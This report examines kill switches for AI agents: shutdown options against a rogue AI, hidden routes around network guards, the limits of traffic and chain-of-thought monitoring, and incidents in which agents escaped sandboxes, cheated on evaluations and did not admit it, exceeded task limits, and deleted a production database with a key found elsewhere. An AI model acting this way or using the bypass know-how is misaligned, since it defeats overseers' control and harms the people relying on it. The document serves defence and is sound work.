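The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, so that their electromagnetic pulses damage electronics below. One explosion would produce a strong pulse over roughly 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. Nobody knows how much equipment would fail even then. A windowless building with metal walls reduces the pulse to about a tenth of its strength, and large data centres may have similar protection. The pulses could also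 wreck the power grids that people would need to fight back, and other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for the start of a war.

Networks constantly announce to each other which addresses they can reach. One way to shut down the internet would be for the largest networks to withdraw these announcements all at once, which would make most of the internet unreachable. But the US government would have to control nearly all of these large networks, and most of them are probably based abroad.

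The system that translates website names into numerical addresses is an easier target. It depends on 13 root servers run by 12 organisations, nine of them based in the United States. But many other computers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would still work for about a day if those servers were shut down. An AI could also use the numerical addresses directly.

Governments could also try to cut the physical connections. They could probably disrupt most traffic by disabling important undersea cables and the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points, where networks connect to each other. But there are more than 1,000 exchange points, as well as satellites and private cables, so some traffic would always get through.

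Any of these shutdowns would also disrupt banking, emergency services, traffic control and industrial systems, and would only slow or contain the AI. Copies using open-weight models would keep running, and people would have to find and remove them without using the internet to coordinate.

Vermeer's remaining option is to use other software against the rogue AI. One type of program would spread from machine to machine and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs. Another would find copies of the rogue AI and delete them. Vermeer considers these somewhat more likely to work than the other options, but highly speculative. The second type might itself be hard to control if it had enough freedom to beat a capable rogue AI. But governments could give it whole data centres to run on, while the rogue AI would have to steal its computing power.

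The paper concludes that existing tools may not be effective, so prevention is essential. It is pessimistic partly because it deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre. Vermeer says these would probably be better whenever the targets are known. Countries that planned together before a crisis would also have more options. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a more ambitious form of joint planning, in which countries build an "Off Switch", the ability to monitor and restrict dangerous AI activities. This could eventually lead to a worldwide halt in development. Such a system would need international agreement long before anyone had to use it.

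### Stopping the part within reach

A partial switch can still be useful, though the sceptics are right that no switch is complete. Stopping the agent with the most dangerous permissions can matter more than stopping the one in charge. The furniture company's security team made a poor choice when it quarantined the laptop, because the sub-agent in the second cloud was changing the prices. Cutting off that sub-agent at 3:00 would have prevented all 300 further mistakes in the company's own shop.

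Most agents today also run on hardware that somebody controls. The strongest models are in data centres, and a company's agents are mostly on machines it owns or rents. Self-replicating agents on strangers' TV boxes are a real concern, but they're a poor reason for a company to leave its own agents without a switch.

Rebholz's advice to control one's own agents and keep other people's out follows from this. Rebholz told IT Brew that existing defences, such as attack detection, still work against AI, but that attacks will come much faster. The worm experiments support the claim that existing defences still work. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that companies can still block the worm's spread by dividing up their networks, isolating infected machines, cancelling stolen credentials and fixing known flaws, none of which requires finding every copy.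 Perez recounts that in July, Hugging Face stopped the intrusion into its systems before it knew whose agents were responsible.

Each defender protects only its own systems, though, and the agents may continue elsewhere. Perez would therefore require a working stop at every site where someone can halt an agent, and give authorities emergency power to order a stop at the infrastructure level. Regulators and independent evaluators would have an enforceable right to see the evidence that justifies a stop. These rules would help with the furniture company's partner, a known business with staff who can answer the phone, but much less with a hijacked TV box whose owner doesn't know it's running a model.

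Companies can make arrangements with their partners without waiting for a law. The furniture company and its partner could agree in advance on whom to call, how quickly the partner must pause its agent, and a label for each shared task so that both sides can find its work. Within its own network, the furniture company can cut an agent off from its model without anyone's permission, but it needs to know every route the agent could use to reach a model.

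## Whether the watched connection is the agent's only way to a model

Cutting a connection stops an agent from choosing new steps only if every route from the agent to any model passes through a guard that blocks it. Blocking the agent's usual model isn't enough if the agent can reach another. That other model might be on the same machine, reachable through a second network card, or inside a service that the agent is still allowed to contact.

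Extra routes are easy to overlook. NVIDIA's *Reference Architecture* describes a design called Secure Agent Workspace, which gives each employee's agents their own virtual machine. A relay called a broker handles every connection between that machine and the company's network, and the design allows no way around it, because "bypass = bypass-everything". Even so, the agents have two network routes to a model: requests to a model on the company's network go through the broker, and requests to an outside provider go through a firewall. An operator who closed only one route could leave the agent working. The design's kill switch avoids this by stopping the whole virtual machine.

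### What makes it true of a Vera Rubin node

NVIDIA makes its "only path" claim about the nodes (individual computers) of a Vera Rubin POD, a data centre system built from several kinds of rack. The claim assumes that the harness and the model run on different nodes.

Whether the agent has another way to a model also depends on the wiring. An AI data centre has a front-end network, which connects its machines to users and applications, and a back-end network, which connects the graphics chips to each other. The BlueField-4 DPU links each machine to the front end, and the SuperNICs link it to the back end. The SuperNICs would be an obvious way around the DPU if software on the host could configure them. With Astra, the DPU sets the SuperNICs' rules, and according to NVIDIA the host's operating system can't change them. An agent that becomes administrator on the host therefore shouldn't be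 able to open a route through a SuperNIC.

However, setting a SuperNIC's rules doesn't let Tower, Sentry's gateway on the DPU, read the SuperNIC's traffic. The SuperNIC enforces the rules in its own hardware, and the data doesn't pass through Tower. An operator who wants Tower to inspect every request to a model therefore has to set rules that stop the SuperNICs from carrying those requests.

The operator also has to keep models off the node where the harness runs. Nodes with Rubin graphics chips can run a model. WWT adds that traffic between graphics chips in the same rack uses NVLink, Nvidia's direct link between chips, and does not pass through a DPU. Harnesses should therefore run on the nodes that have only Vera processors.

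Even those nodes could run a small model. WWT gives Vera's memory speed as up to 1.2 terabytes per second. A model with 27 billion parameters takes up about 13.5 gigabytes if each parameter is compressed to four bits, and the processor has to read all of it to produce each token. This sets an upper limit on speed:

1,200 GB per second ÷ 13.5 GB per token ≈ 89 tokens per second

Real speeds would be lower, but a third of that speed would keep an agent going. Qwen3.6-27B is this size, and it copied itself in a third of its attempts in the Palisade Research tests. The agent would have to get the file onto the node before the connection is cut, and a 13.5-gigabyte download is conspicuous. An operator can make this much harder by blocking the sites that host model files and checking shared storage for copies.

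So the claim is reasonable for a Vera Rubin node that an operator has set up with this in mind. Vera Rubin nodes are becoming more common. Ian Buck of Nvidia said in December that the company was making more than 1,000 Vera Rubin racks a month, according to MarketBeat's *NVIDIA Unveils AI Agent Servers and SpaceX Orbital Computing Platform at GTC*. But many agents run on other hardware.

### Agent and model in one box

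When NVIDIA announced the OpenShell Reference Architecture, it tied Sentry to BlueField-4 and listed desktop machines such as DGX Spark and RTX Spark separately. Owners of those desktops presumably get OpenShell without Sentry.

A guard on the network card would miss an agent's calls to a model on the same machine. Classmethod's *I tried running NVIDIA NemoClaw on DGX Spark* describes running a sandboxed agent and an Nvidia model with 120 billion parameters on one DGX Spark with 128 gigabytes of memory. At four bits each, the parameters take up about 60 gigabytes, less than half the memory. Unplugging the machine's network cable would not cut the agent off from this model.

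OpenShell can close the route to a local model in some arrangements. If the model runs on the host but outside the sandbox, the agent reaches it through inference.local, and the operator can close that route by pointing the address somewhere else. Deleting every address from the network policy leaves the route open, because NVIDIA makes inference.local the one built-in exception to default deny.

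If the model runs inside the sandbox, the agent's requests to it never leave the sandbox, so OpenShell has no route to close. Nvidia's *Run Local Inference with Ollama* recommends this arrangement for people who use Ollama, a popular program for running models. Nvidia supplies a ready-made sandbox that contains Ollama and several coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex. To cut off the agent's access to a local model, the operator has to stop Ollama or the whole sandbox. Ollama can also send requests to models on its own cloud servers, and the user chooses between local and cloud by changing the model's name. An agent that loses its cloud model could therefore continue with a local one through the same program.

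People often run models locally for privacy, and OpenShell supports this well. According to NVIDIA, OpenShell's file and network rules still apply when a sandbox has access to a graphics chip, so the operator can still block outside model providers. Keeping both the data and the model on the machine protects the data best, but it also makes a network kill switch least useful, because the agent can reach the model without the network.

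A company can make the kill switch work again by moving the agent off the employee's laptop and into a workspace the company controls. NVIDIA's Secure Agent Workspace design does this, using the laptop only as a screen and keyboard.

The same problem can arise on a server that has a BlueField-4. In December 2026 Nvidia announced the Vera RTX PRO Server, which it says contains SuperNICs and BlueField-4 DPUs. MarketBeat reports that the server combines two Vera processors with eight graphics chips and can support thousands of agents. Nvidia intends the graphics chips mainly to speed up agents' tools, such as simulation and data analysis software. But if an operator also used them to run a model for the agents, their requests to it wouldn't have to leave the server, and a quarantine at the network card wouldn't stop those requests.

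Designers may also want to send traffic around the DPU to get more bandwidth. Nvidia is moving this server's storage traffic from BlueField-4 to the SuperNICs, according to Head Topics' *Nvidia Shifts AI Storage to ConnectX SuperNICS for Better Speed*. Nvidia estimates that each graphics chip needs at least 35 gigabytes (280 gigabits) per second to avoid sitting idle, but eight chips sharing one 800-gigabit BlueField-4 get only 100 gigabits per second each.

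WWT wrote in June that all Ethernet traffic between racks crosses a BlueField-4, but that wouldn't be true of servers that use the new storage route. Most storage traffic is probably harmless, but a shared folder can carry requests to a model if a program on another machine reads questions from it, sends them to the model and writes back the answers.

### Rented servers and older servers

A company that rents a server with a BlueField card in it may not control the card. Cloud companies run their own software on the card to keep their customers apart, and a customer who could change that software could interfere with others. NVIDIA therefore keeps the card's management functions out of customers' reach. The customer gets Sentry only if the cloud company offers it, and should find out who can order a quarantine and how quickly.

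OpenShell doesn't depend on the card. Pogorelec reports that the architecture can run on cloud operating systems from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The customer can also use the cloud's own firewall, which sits outside the rented virtual machine, so an agent that gains administrator rights on that machine can't switch it off.

NVIDIA's *Security And Governance Model* covers this case for Secure Agent Workspace. If an agent takes over the operating system in its virtual machine, the operator can still spot unusual traffic at the edge of the workspace, stop the machine, cancel the user's login and rebuild the machine from a clean copy. The document lists DPUs as an "optional, future" addition.

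Nvidia's design therefore has a working kill switch without Sentry, which weakens the case that the switch has to be in the network card. A firewall satisfies the only-path condition just as well as a DPU if all the traffic has to cross it and the agent can't change it. The DPU adds protection if the agent breaks out of its virtual machine and takes over the software that runs the host's virtual machines. The Secure Agent Workspace document leaves defending against that attack to the cloud or virtualisation provider. Unlike a firewall, a DPU running Argus can also check which programs are running.

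An older server with no DPU has no Sentry, but OpenShell still works on it, and the operator can cut the server off at a firewall or at the network switch it plugs into. A firewall at the edge of the company's network can block an outside provider, but requests to a model server in the same building may never pass through it. The switch is a better place to cut the server off because all of the server's wired traffic should cross it, provided the server has no second connection.

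NVIDIA's *RDG for DPF Zero Trust (DPF-ZT) with Argus DPU service* (2026) explains how to run Argus on older servers that have BlueField-3. Argus's reports on these servers include fingerprints of the software libraries that programs have loaded. These fingerprints could help an operator find a hidden local model, because programs that run models tend to load a few well-known libraries. The operator still needs a separate network filter to cut the agent off.

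### InfiniBand and services with their own models

InfiniBand is a fast type of network that often connects the graphics chips in large training clusters. According to WWT, InfiniBand traffic in Vera Rubin systems goes through the SuperNICs, not BlueField-4. Argus can still gather some information about this traffic from the host's memory, but Tower can't inspect or block a request sent over InfiniBand.

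InfiniBand gives an agent a second route to a model only if a model server accepts requests over it. Training clusters mostly use InfiniBand to move data between graphics chips, but it can also carry ordinary internet traffic, so a careless configuration could open that route. It isn't clear that Astra would close it, because NVIDIA describes Astra's control of the back-end network in terms of Ethernet. The simplest precaution is to keep harnesses off machines with InfiniBand. A working OpenShell sandbox should also block the route unless the operator has given programs inside it direct access to the InfiniBand hardware, because those programs can otherwise reach the network only through the proxy.

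Permitted services are a more common problem, because many now contain their own models. If the accounting service adds an assistant that answers questions in plain language, and Sentry blocks only the agent's usual model, a program on the host could describe the task to the assistant and ask what to do next. The ordinary harness wouldn't do this by itself, and the assistant might refuse or give poor answers. But agents do sometimes find other models, as the OpenAI agent did when it reached an outside chatbot from its sandbox in September.

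The invoice agent's policy only lets it look up suppliers and create drafts, so the policy would block the assistant if OpenShell enforced rules about methods and paths. A policy that allowed every request to the service would let the agent use the assistant. Nvidia's design for the workspace firewall allows approved business software and partners' agents as well as hosted models, so the operator must find out which of these services can answer a free-form question.

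Default settings can also leave obvious routes open. Docker's *Local policy* describes three presets for the company's agent sandboxes. The middle one, "Balanced", blocks all addresses except those on a list, but by default the list includes AI providers, code hosts and common cloud services. An operator who blocks one provider to cut off an agent may therefore leave several others available.

A full quarantine closes all of these network routes that cross the guard. This is a good reason to cut all of an agent's traffic in an emergency instead of only its requests to the model.

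| Set-up | Is Sentry present? | What Sentry can observe | What OpenShell alone enforces | Does a network quarantine cut off every model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vera Rubin node with the model elsewhere | Yes, if the operator installs it | Requests, answers and running programs | File, process and network rules | Yes, if the SuperNICs can't reach a model and the node has none |
| Vera RTX PRO Server with a local model | Possible | Network traffic and running programs, but not local model calls | The same rules, and the route to a model outside the sandbox | No |
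| DGX Spark or RTX Spark with a local model | Apparently not | Nothing | The same rules, and the route to a model outside the sandbox | No |
| Rented cloud server | Only if the cloud company offers it | Depends on the cloud company's service | File, process and network rules | Yes, if the cloud's firewall or DPU covers every route and there is no local model |
| Older server without a DPU | No | Nothing | File, process and network rules | Only if an outside firewall or switch covers every route and there is no local model |
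| Older server with a BlueField-3 | Argus only | Running programs and their connections | File, process and network rules | Yes, if a filter covers every route and there is no local model |
| Node with an InfiniBand link to a model server | Yes, but not on that link | Limited information from the host's memory | No InfiniBand access by default | Not unless the operator closes the link separately |
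| Permitted service with its own model | Yes, on a node with Sentry | Requests to the service | Rules on methods and paths, if in enforce mode | Yes, but the service can finish work it has already accepted |

The OpenShell column assumes that the agent hasn't taken over the host. If it has, only the guards outside the host still count.

### What continues after the cut

Cutting an agent off from every model only stops it from making new decisions. NVIDIA's *What Secure Agent Workspace Is Not* points out that agents write and run code on their host even for jobs like summarising email, so an operator should expect some of that code to keep running after the cut.

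A script can also contain decisions that the agent made in advance. Before the quarantine, the invoice agent might have written a script that uploads a folder to one address, tries a second if the first fails, and deletes the folder if both fail. The quarantine would stop both uploads and so trigger the deletion. This would work without access to a model, because the agent worked out the alternatives when it wrote the script. But the script can't deal with a problem that the agent didn't foresee.

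If the sandbox is intact, OpenShell's file rules still apply to the script, so it can't delete a folder it is only allowed to read.

Scheduled jobs also continue, and each one starts with whatever access it has at the time. A job that fails at midnight because the machine is in quarantine may succeed the next night if the operator has reconnected the machine without removing the job. The harness may also resume the task by itself if it has been retrying its last request to the model, since it could get an answer soon after the quarantine ends. The operator therefore has to clean up the machine before reconnecting it.

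Rebuilding the virtual machine removes most of these leftovers. In Secure Agent Workspace, Nvidia periodically replaces the machine's operating system with a fresh copy, which removes anything an agent has hidden there. Files stored elsewhere, like the furniture company's price list, need a separate check.

The rebuild also does not affect messages the agent has already sent. Draft bills are still in the accounting service, where a person may approve them the next morning. If the agent asked the service's assistant to match a year's payments to invoices, the assistant can finish the job on the service's own computers. The operator has to cancel such work through the service, using a record of what the agent requested.

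### How an operator could show that coverage is complete

Nvidia's launch figures for Sentry don't measure how many routes to a model a quarantine closes, so an operator would have to measure this on its own equipment.

The operator first needs to list every network connection on each machine that can run an agent, including SuperNICs, InfiniBand, Wi-Fi and management ports. The list should also include every model reachable from the machine, such as hosted models, models on the company's network, model files on local disks and assistants inside permitted services. Each combination of a connection and a model is a possible route.

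The operator can then put a machine in quarantine and try them all. NVIDIA's instructions for Inference Routing include a test command that sends a request to inference.local to check that the model answers. During a quarantine, the same request should fail. The operator should repeat the tests as an administrator on the host with OpenShell switched off, because Sentry is supposed to work even then.

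The tests should also measure how long after a cut the last answer arrives. OpenShell allows pauses of up to two minutes in the middle of an answer from inference.local, so an operator needs to test whether a cut ends an answer already in progress or only blocks the next request.

A large company can't test every machine every day, so it might test a random sample. If 300 machines all pass, it can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 1 percent of its machines have an open route, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. In a company with 10,000 machines, nearly 100 could still have an open route. Sampling is good for finding common mistakes, but an agent looking for a way out needs only one open route that the sample missed.

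Between tests, the operator can compare records from both ends of the connection. Suppose a provider recorded 1,000,000 requests made with the company's keys in a week, and the guards recorded only 998,700 of them. The other 1,300 took a route that the guards didn't cover, or the guards failed to record them. This comparison would catch a forgotten network card or a harness on an unprotected laptop. It would miss a local model and any requests made with someone else's key. To find local models, the operator has to look for model files, unexplained use of graphics chips and the libraries that Argus can report.

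OpenShell's log of blocked connections is weaker evidence. A request that went around the proxy leaves no entry, so an empty log could mean either that no agent tried to get out or that one succeeded.

The test results also go out of date. A new permitted address, an extra network card or an assistant added to an existing service can create another route to a model without any change to the guard. An operator who wants to rely on the switch has to rerun the tests after each such change.

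## What agent traffic shows and what it hides

A guard that covers every route to a model still needs a basis for cutting an agent off, which depends on how much of the traffic it can read. A monitor may have only encrypted traffic, decrypt that traffic, or also read the host's memory, as Argus does.

| What the monitor has | What it learns | What it can decide | What it can't decide |
|---|---|---|---|
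| Encrypted traffic | Addresses, times and sizes | Whether the destination is on the list, and whether the amount of data is unusual | Whether a request reads a record or deletes it |
| Decrypted traffic | The text of requests and answers | Whether the policy allows this method, path or tool call | Which program on the host sent the request |
| Decrypted traffic and host memory | The programs running, their fingerprints and their connections | Whether an approved, unaltered program sent the request | Whether the request serves the task |

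None of the three methods would detect the mistake in the draft bill for £94,000. In encrypted traffic, that bill is about one byte longer than the correct one for £9,400. A gateway that decrypts the request can read the amount, but it has to compare that amount with the invoice to find the mistake. The host's memory shows that the approved harness sent the bill, but it would show the same for the correct bill.

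### What encrypted traffic gives away

Encryption hides the content of a message but not its length. TLS adds a roughly fixed number of bytes to whatever it encrypts, so the size of an encrypted packet reveals the size of the text inside. Many model providers stream their answers, sending each token as soon as the model generates it, so anyone who can watch the connection can record the length of each token and the pauses between tokens.

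McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, tested how well packet sizes and timings alone reveal a conversation's topic. They asked 28 commercial models whether money laundering is legal, in 100 wordings, and mixed these questions with 11,716 unrelated ones from Quora. They trained classifiers to pick out the money-laundering conversations. Their score combines how many of the target conversations a classifier finds with how many of its flags are correct. A perfect classifier scores 100 percent, and guessing scores about 50 percent. The best classifier scored more than 97 percent on 17 of the 28 models. The lowest result was 71 percent, for Amazon's Nova Lite.

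McDonald and Bar Or present this as an attack by an eavesdropper, such as an internet provider or a government. An operator's monitor that can't decrypt traffic has the same information, so it could use the same method.

A classifier would probably do worse on a busy network than in the experiment. Nearly half of the experiment's conversations were about money laundering, but hardly any would be on a real network. So McDonald and Bar Or projected their results to a network with 10,000 other conversations for each one about money laundering. For 17 models, they estimated that a classifier could find a fifth of the money-laundering conversations with no false alarms.

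That estimate is shaky because the researchers had too little data to measure such a low error rate. A classifier that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 ordinary conversations would make only about one such mistake in their whole collection. The researchers themselves recommend reading the estimate conservatively. Accuracy also falls quickly when a classifier has to find more of the target conversations. With OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, if a classifier were set to find half of them, about nine in ten of the conversations it flagged would be false alarms.

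Providers are also weakening the signal. After McDonald and Bar Or reported the problem, OpenAI and Microsoft began adding random padding to streamed answers. In a test on one model, padding lowered the score from 97.5 to 92.9 percent. Padding improves users' privacy but also makes an operator's monitor less accurate.

A more basic problem is that the researchers chose the topic in advance. A classifier trained to find conversations about money laundering won't find an agent copying customer records, and an operator seldom knows beforehand what its agent will do wrong.

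### Recognising an agent by its rhythm

Agents produce more distinctive traffic than chatbots because they work in steps and use tools. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, recorded encrypted traffic between users and hosted agents. When an agent generated an image, the traffic consisted of some text, a pause and then a large burst of data. Writing and running code produced a long exchange in several stages.

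The AgentPrint system counts the packets and bytes in short slices of time and passes the counts to a neural network. It recognised five types of behaviour with 94.1 percent accuracy. It also identified which of 50 agents a person was using with 86.7 percent accuracy, though it did somewhat worse when the traffic included agents that weren't in its training data.

Sentry monitors the connection between an agent and its model and tools, which neither study recorded. That traffic might reveal more, because calls to different tools often go to different addresses. On a busy machine, though, a proxy may send several agents' requests to a provider over one connection, and a monitor outside the machine can't easily separate them.

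An operator has an advantage over a spy because it knows which agents it runs and can record their normal traffic. The invoice agent does much the same thing every day, so it seems reasonable to inspect it more closely if its traffic begins to resemble a coding agent's. Such a change would be a poor basis for automatic quarantine, since an unusually long invoice might also cause it.

### What gets in the way of decryption

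A gateway can't always decrypt an agent's traffic by terminating TLS. When it can, a single request to the model can reveal a lot, because a harness like Codex includes the history of the task so far.

Some programs reject the gateway's certificate even if the host accepts it, because their developers have "pinned" them to a particular certificate or issuer. Pinning is meant to prevent interception, and it blocks an employer's gateway as well as a criminal's. When the connection fails, the operator must either do without the program or exempt its destination from decryption. For exempted destinations, the monitor can record only addresses, times and sizes.

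A program can also encrypt content before sending it. If the invoice agent attached a password-protected archive to a draft bill, the gateway could read the bill and see the archive's size, but couldn't determine whether the archive contained one invoice or the whole folder. The operator could block any attachment the gateway can't read, which would cause few problems for an invoice agent but would stop a backup program that encrypts all its files. Some model services also have customers encrypt their prompts, which the gateway can't read because only protected hardware at the provider can decrypt them.

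A program on the host can also detect decryption fairly easily by examining the certificate it receives and finding that the operator issued it. NVIDIA nonetheless describes Sentry as beyond the agent's "reach and knowledge". An agent that suspects monitoring may behave differently.

### The privacy cost of reading everything

A gateway that decrypts all traffic reads a lot that has nothing to do with safety. People ask models about their illnesses, legal problems and colleagues. A coding agent's prompts contain source code and sometimes passwords, and an agent that sorts email sends its owner's correspondence to the model. If the operator keeps all this as evidence, anyone who breaks into the archive can read it.

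An operator can limit the damage by keeping the full text only when an alarm goes off and otherwise recording just the gateway's decisions. But investigators may later need the text from before the alarm to find out how the trouble started.

Memory monitoring can also expose private information. Argus reports the full command that started each program, and commands often contain names and search terms. If an agent searches a spreadsheet of sick leave for one employee, the employee's name could end up in the security log. NVIDIA therefore goes too far when it asserts, in its older guide to Argus, that the service doesn't violate privacy because it takes information only from the kernel's own records.

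### What memory adds

Argus can supply details that a gateway can't get from the traffic. Its reports can identify the program that launched a suspicious one, which helps an investigator trace a homemade program back to the agent that started it. Argus also raises an alert when part of a running program's memory becomes executable. This can mean that someone has inserted new code into an approved program, which wouldn't change the fingerprint of the file on disk. Web browsers and some other ordinary software also make memory executable routinely, so the alert needs interpretation.

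If the older version of Argus couldn't find a map of the host's kernel automatically, the operator had to build one by hand and rebuild it after every kernel update. Without a matching map, Argus reports an error and can't interpret the host's memory. It may also be unable to read memory that the hardware encrypts.

Even with a perfect map, the kernel's records don't explain why a model chose a particular action.

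### Why readable requests don't settle intent

A harmful step can look just like a permitted one. In July 2026, AISI reported that five leading models had all cheated in cybersecurity tests, with 475 runs per model, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). One model was working on a task that AISI had accidentally made unsolvable. It wrote and ran code on an outside service, then used it to try to reach AISI's own evaluation systems.

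Coding agents often run code on outside services, so a gateway inspecting the first of those requests might not have flagged it. But the attempt to reach AISI's systems set off a security alert. When AISI later asked the models whether they had cheated, they admitted it and called it wrong less than half the time.

The model's reasoning might be a better place to look for intent. Before acting, most advanced models write out a chain of thought in which they consider what to do next. But a gateway often can't read it, because many providers withhold the full text and return only a summary or nothing. In Codex, the reasoning comes back encrypted, so the harness can store it and send it with the next request but can't read it. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own server can read the full text, since it controls the software that runs the model.

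Even official testers may have to rely on a summary of a model's reasoning. While AISI was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos in July, the model attacked a real open-source project that it had mistaken for part of the test. A second model was summarising Mythos's reasoning, and at one point the summariser apparently refused to continue because the content was too deceptive, according to Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control*. A monitor that depended on those summaries would have been missing information when the reasoning most needed checking.

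*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists five successive conditions that must all hold for monitoring of written reasoning to work, the last being that the monitor catches the harm. At an operator's gateway, the provider must also send the reasoning in readable form before any of these conditions apply.

Having the full reasoning can also make a monitor worse. In a simulation described in Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, for violations. It missed 19 percent of the violations when it had only the actions, and 51 percent when it also had the full chain of thought. OpenAI didn't explain the difference or say how many records the comparison included. The reason may be that a well-argued justification makes a bad action look acceptable. In other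 experiments, the reasoning helped monitors find problems they missed when they had only the actions, so operators should probably test a monitor both with and without the reasoning before relying on it.

### Reasoning that models don't write down

Even the full text is becoming a less complete guide to what a model is doing. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warned that readable reasoning might not last, partly because it could depend on how developers then trained models. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are now weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), says some are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

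凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, describes how AISI gave models maths problems without letting them write down any working. Researchers rated each problem by how long a strong competition student would need to solve it. Earlier models could solve problems rated at up to about 6 minutes, while GPT-6 Astra could solve problems rated at about 40 minutes. A monitor that reads only written reasoning would have no record of that work.

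AISI also told models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still had difficulty sustaining it over tens of thousands of words. OpenAI found a similar improvement in its tests. When the reasoning was about 1,000 tokens long, GPT-6 Astra followed instructions to alter it 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 16.1 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*.

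Another AISI experiment is closer to the case of a gateway that does not receive the model's reasoning from the provider. Models tried to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45 percent of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models.

The model escaped undetected in 45 percent of the runs in which it tried to escape. It refused to try in 64 percent of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16 percent of all runs. AISI was testing a pre-release version of the model with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions, which is encouraging for operators with strong sandboxes.

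OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) identifies some of the causes. Models that were better at predicting text after their initial training could solve harder problems without written reasoning. Some changes to a model's internal design had the same effect. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* reports that OpenAI recently changed its models' design so they can compute for longer before producing each token. Models can also gain more control over what they write in their reasoning through reinforcement learning, in which developers reward successful attempts at a task, or through training on text generated by other models.

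Developers want better text prediction because it makes models more capable, so they are unlikely to give it up for monitoring. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) argues that AI companies should at least publish how each improvement affects what their models can do without written reasoning. Companies could also use a smaller model that reasons longer. Инк, a Russian business publication, notes that such a model can sometimes match a larger one and is easier to monitor, but needs more computing power to run.

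None of this shows that models are hiding their intentions. OpenAI calls its two measures imperfect proxies, and Инк reports that in some tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at getting past monitors. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says its evidence of evasion comes largely from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring. Overall, the model was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning, but it has found no sign that the decline will reverse by itself.

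### Blocking without understanding

The best defense against all these problems is default deny, which blocks every destination the operator hasn't listed, regardless of why the agent is trying to connect. An agent might copy the invoice folder without writing anything about it, but it still has to send the copy to some address. Pinned certificates and encrypted archives don't get around the block because they don't hide that address.

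Default deny also seems to influence models when it is written as an instruction. In AISI's simulated cybersecurity tests, GPT-6 Astra attacked outside targets through their software suppliers in 29.2 percent of runs. It often recognised the task's limits in its reasoning but went beyond them anyway. It did so much less often when the testers told it that anything not listed was out of scope, Financial Express reports. Such an instruction takes little effort to add and is worth including, but it doesn't replace a network rule.

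OpenAI relies on the same principle for its own research. Since the Hugging Face break-in, it has decided to train its most advanced models with no live internet access, and its network perimeters cut whole clusters off from the internet. According to BusinessToday's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the agent that escaped in September still got out through a mistake in the set-up of DNS, the system that translates website names into addresses. Blocking the internet was the right rule, but OpenAI hadn't applied it to every route. The company's monitoring system, which tries to interpret what models are doing, raised the alert, so monitoring is still worth having alongside default deny.

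The list of destinations also has to be narrow. Many websites share a network address with others at the same hosting company, so a rule based on addresses alone can allow more than the operator intended. Decryption and memory monitoring allow narrower rules, which leave the operator fewer requests to judge by their content.

For the invoice agent, that leaves little more than the draft bills, which a person checks anyway. It leaves far more for a research agent that needs to read the open web. Its operator has to judge what the agent is doing from the content of its traffic, early enough to prevent damage.

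## Whether an agent can be caught before it does damage

The time it takes to stop an agent covers four steps. A harmful act has to become visible to a monitor, the monitor or a person has to judge it harmful, a person or an automated system has to decide to stop the agent, and the stop has to take effect. This prevents the damage only if all four steps finish before the act becomes irreversible.

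Nvidia's "milliseconds" refers to the fourth part of the delay. It can refer to the whole delay only when an agent breaks a fixed rule, such as one that limits it to a list of permitted addresses, because the operator already made the judgement and the decision when writing the policy.

Without a fixed rule for when to cut off an agent, most of the delay comes from deciding whether to do it. OpenAI's 35-second halt, for instance, would not have resolved the staff's confusion in September about whether to stop the agent that had reached an outside chatbot.

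The parts may also belong to separate controls. MuleSoft's *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents* describes one policy that flags risky behaviour for a person to review and another that blocks the flagged agent. The security company Check Point has connected its own checks to the policy controls in Amazon's agent service, as Gibson (2026) reports in *Check Point announces integration with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*. A buyer who knows how fast one part works still doesn't know how long the whole response takes.

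### The nine-second deletion

The agent in Fortune's example took nine seconds to delete the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to April 24, 2026. The company's founder, Jer Crane, gave a first-hand account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

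The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in the staging environment, which is used for testing changes, when it ran into a credential that didn't match. To fix the problem, it decided to delete a storage volume at Railway, the cloud company that hosted PocketOS's data. It searched for a key, found one in an unrelated file and used it to send Railway a single deletion request. The agent had guessed that the volume was used only for testing, but the volume held the production database.

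| Time | What happened | What could still have prevented the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Before the request | The agent looks for a key and finds one in an unrelated file | A file rule that kept the key out of its reach |
| 0 seconds | The agent sends the request to delete the volume | A guard that held or blocked the request |
| 0 to 9 seconds | Railway deletes the volume | A delay or a confirmation step at Railway |
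| Within 10 minutes | Crane alerts Railway's chief executive on X | Only recovery |
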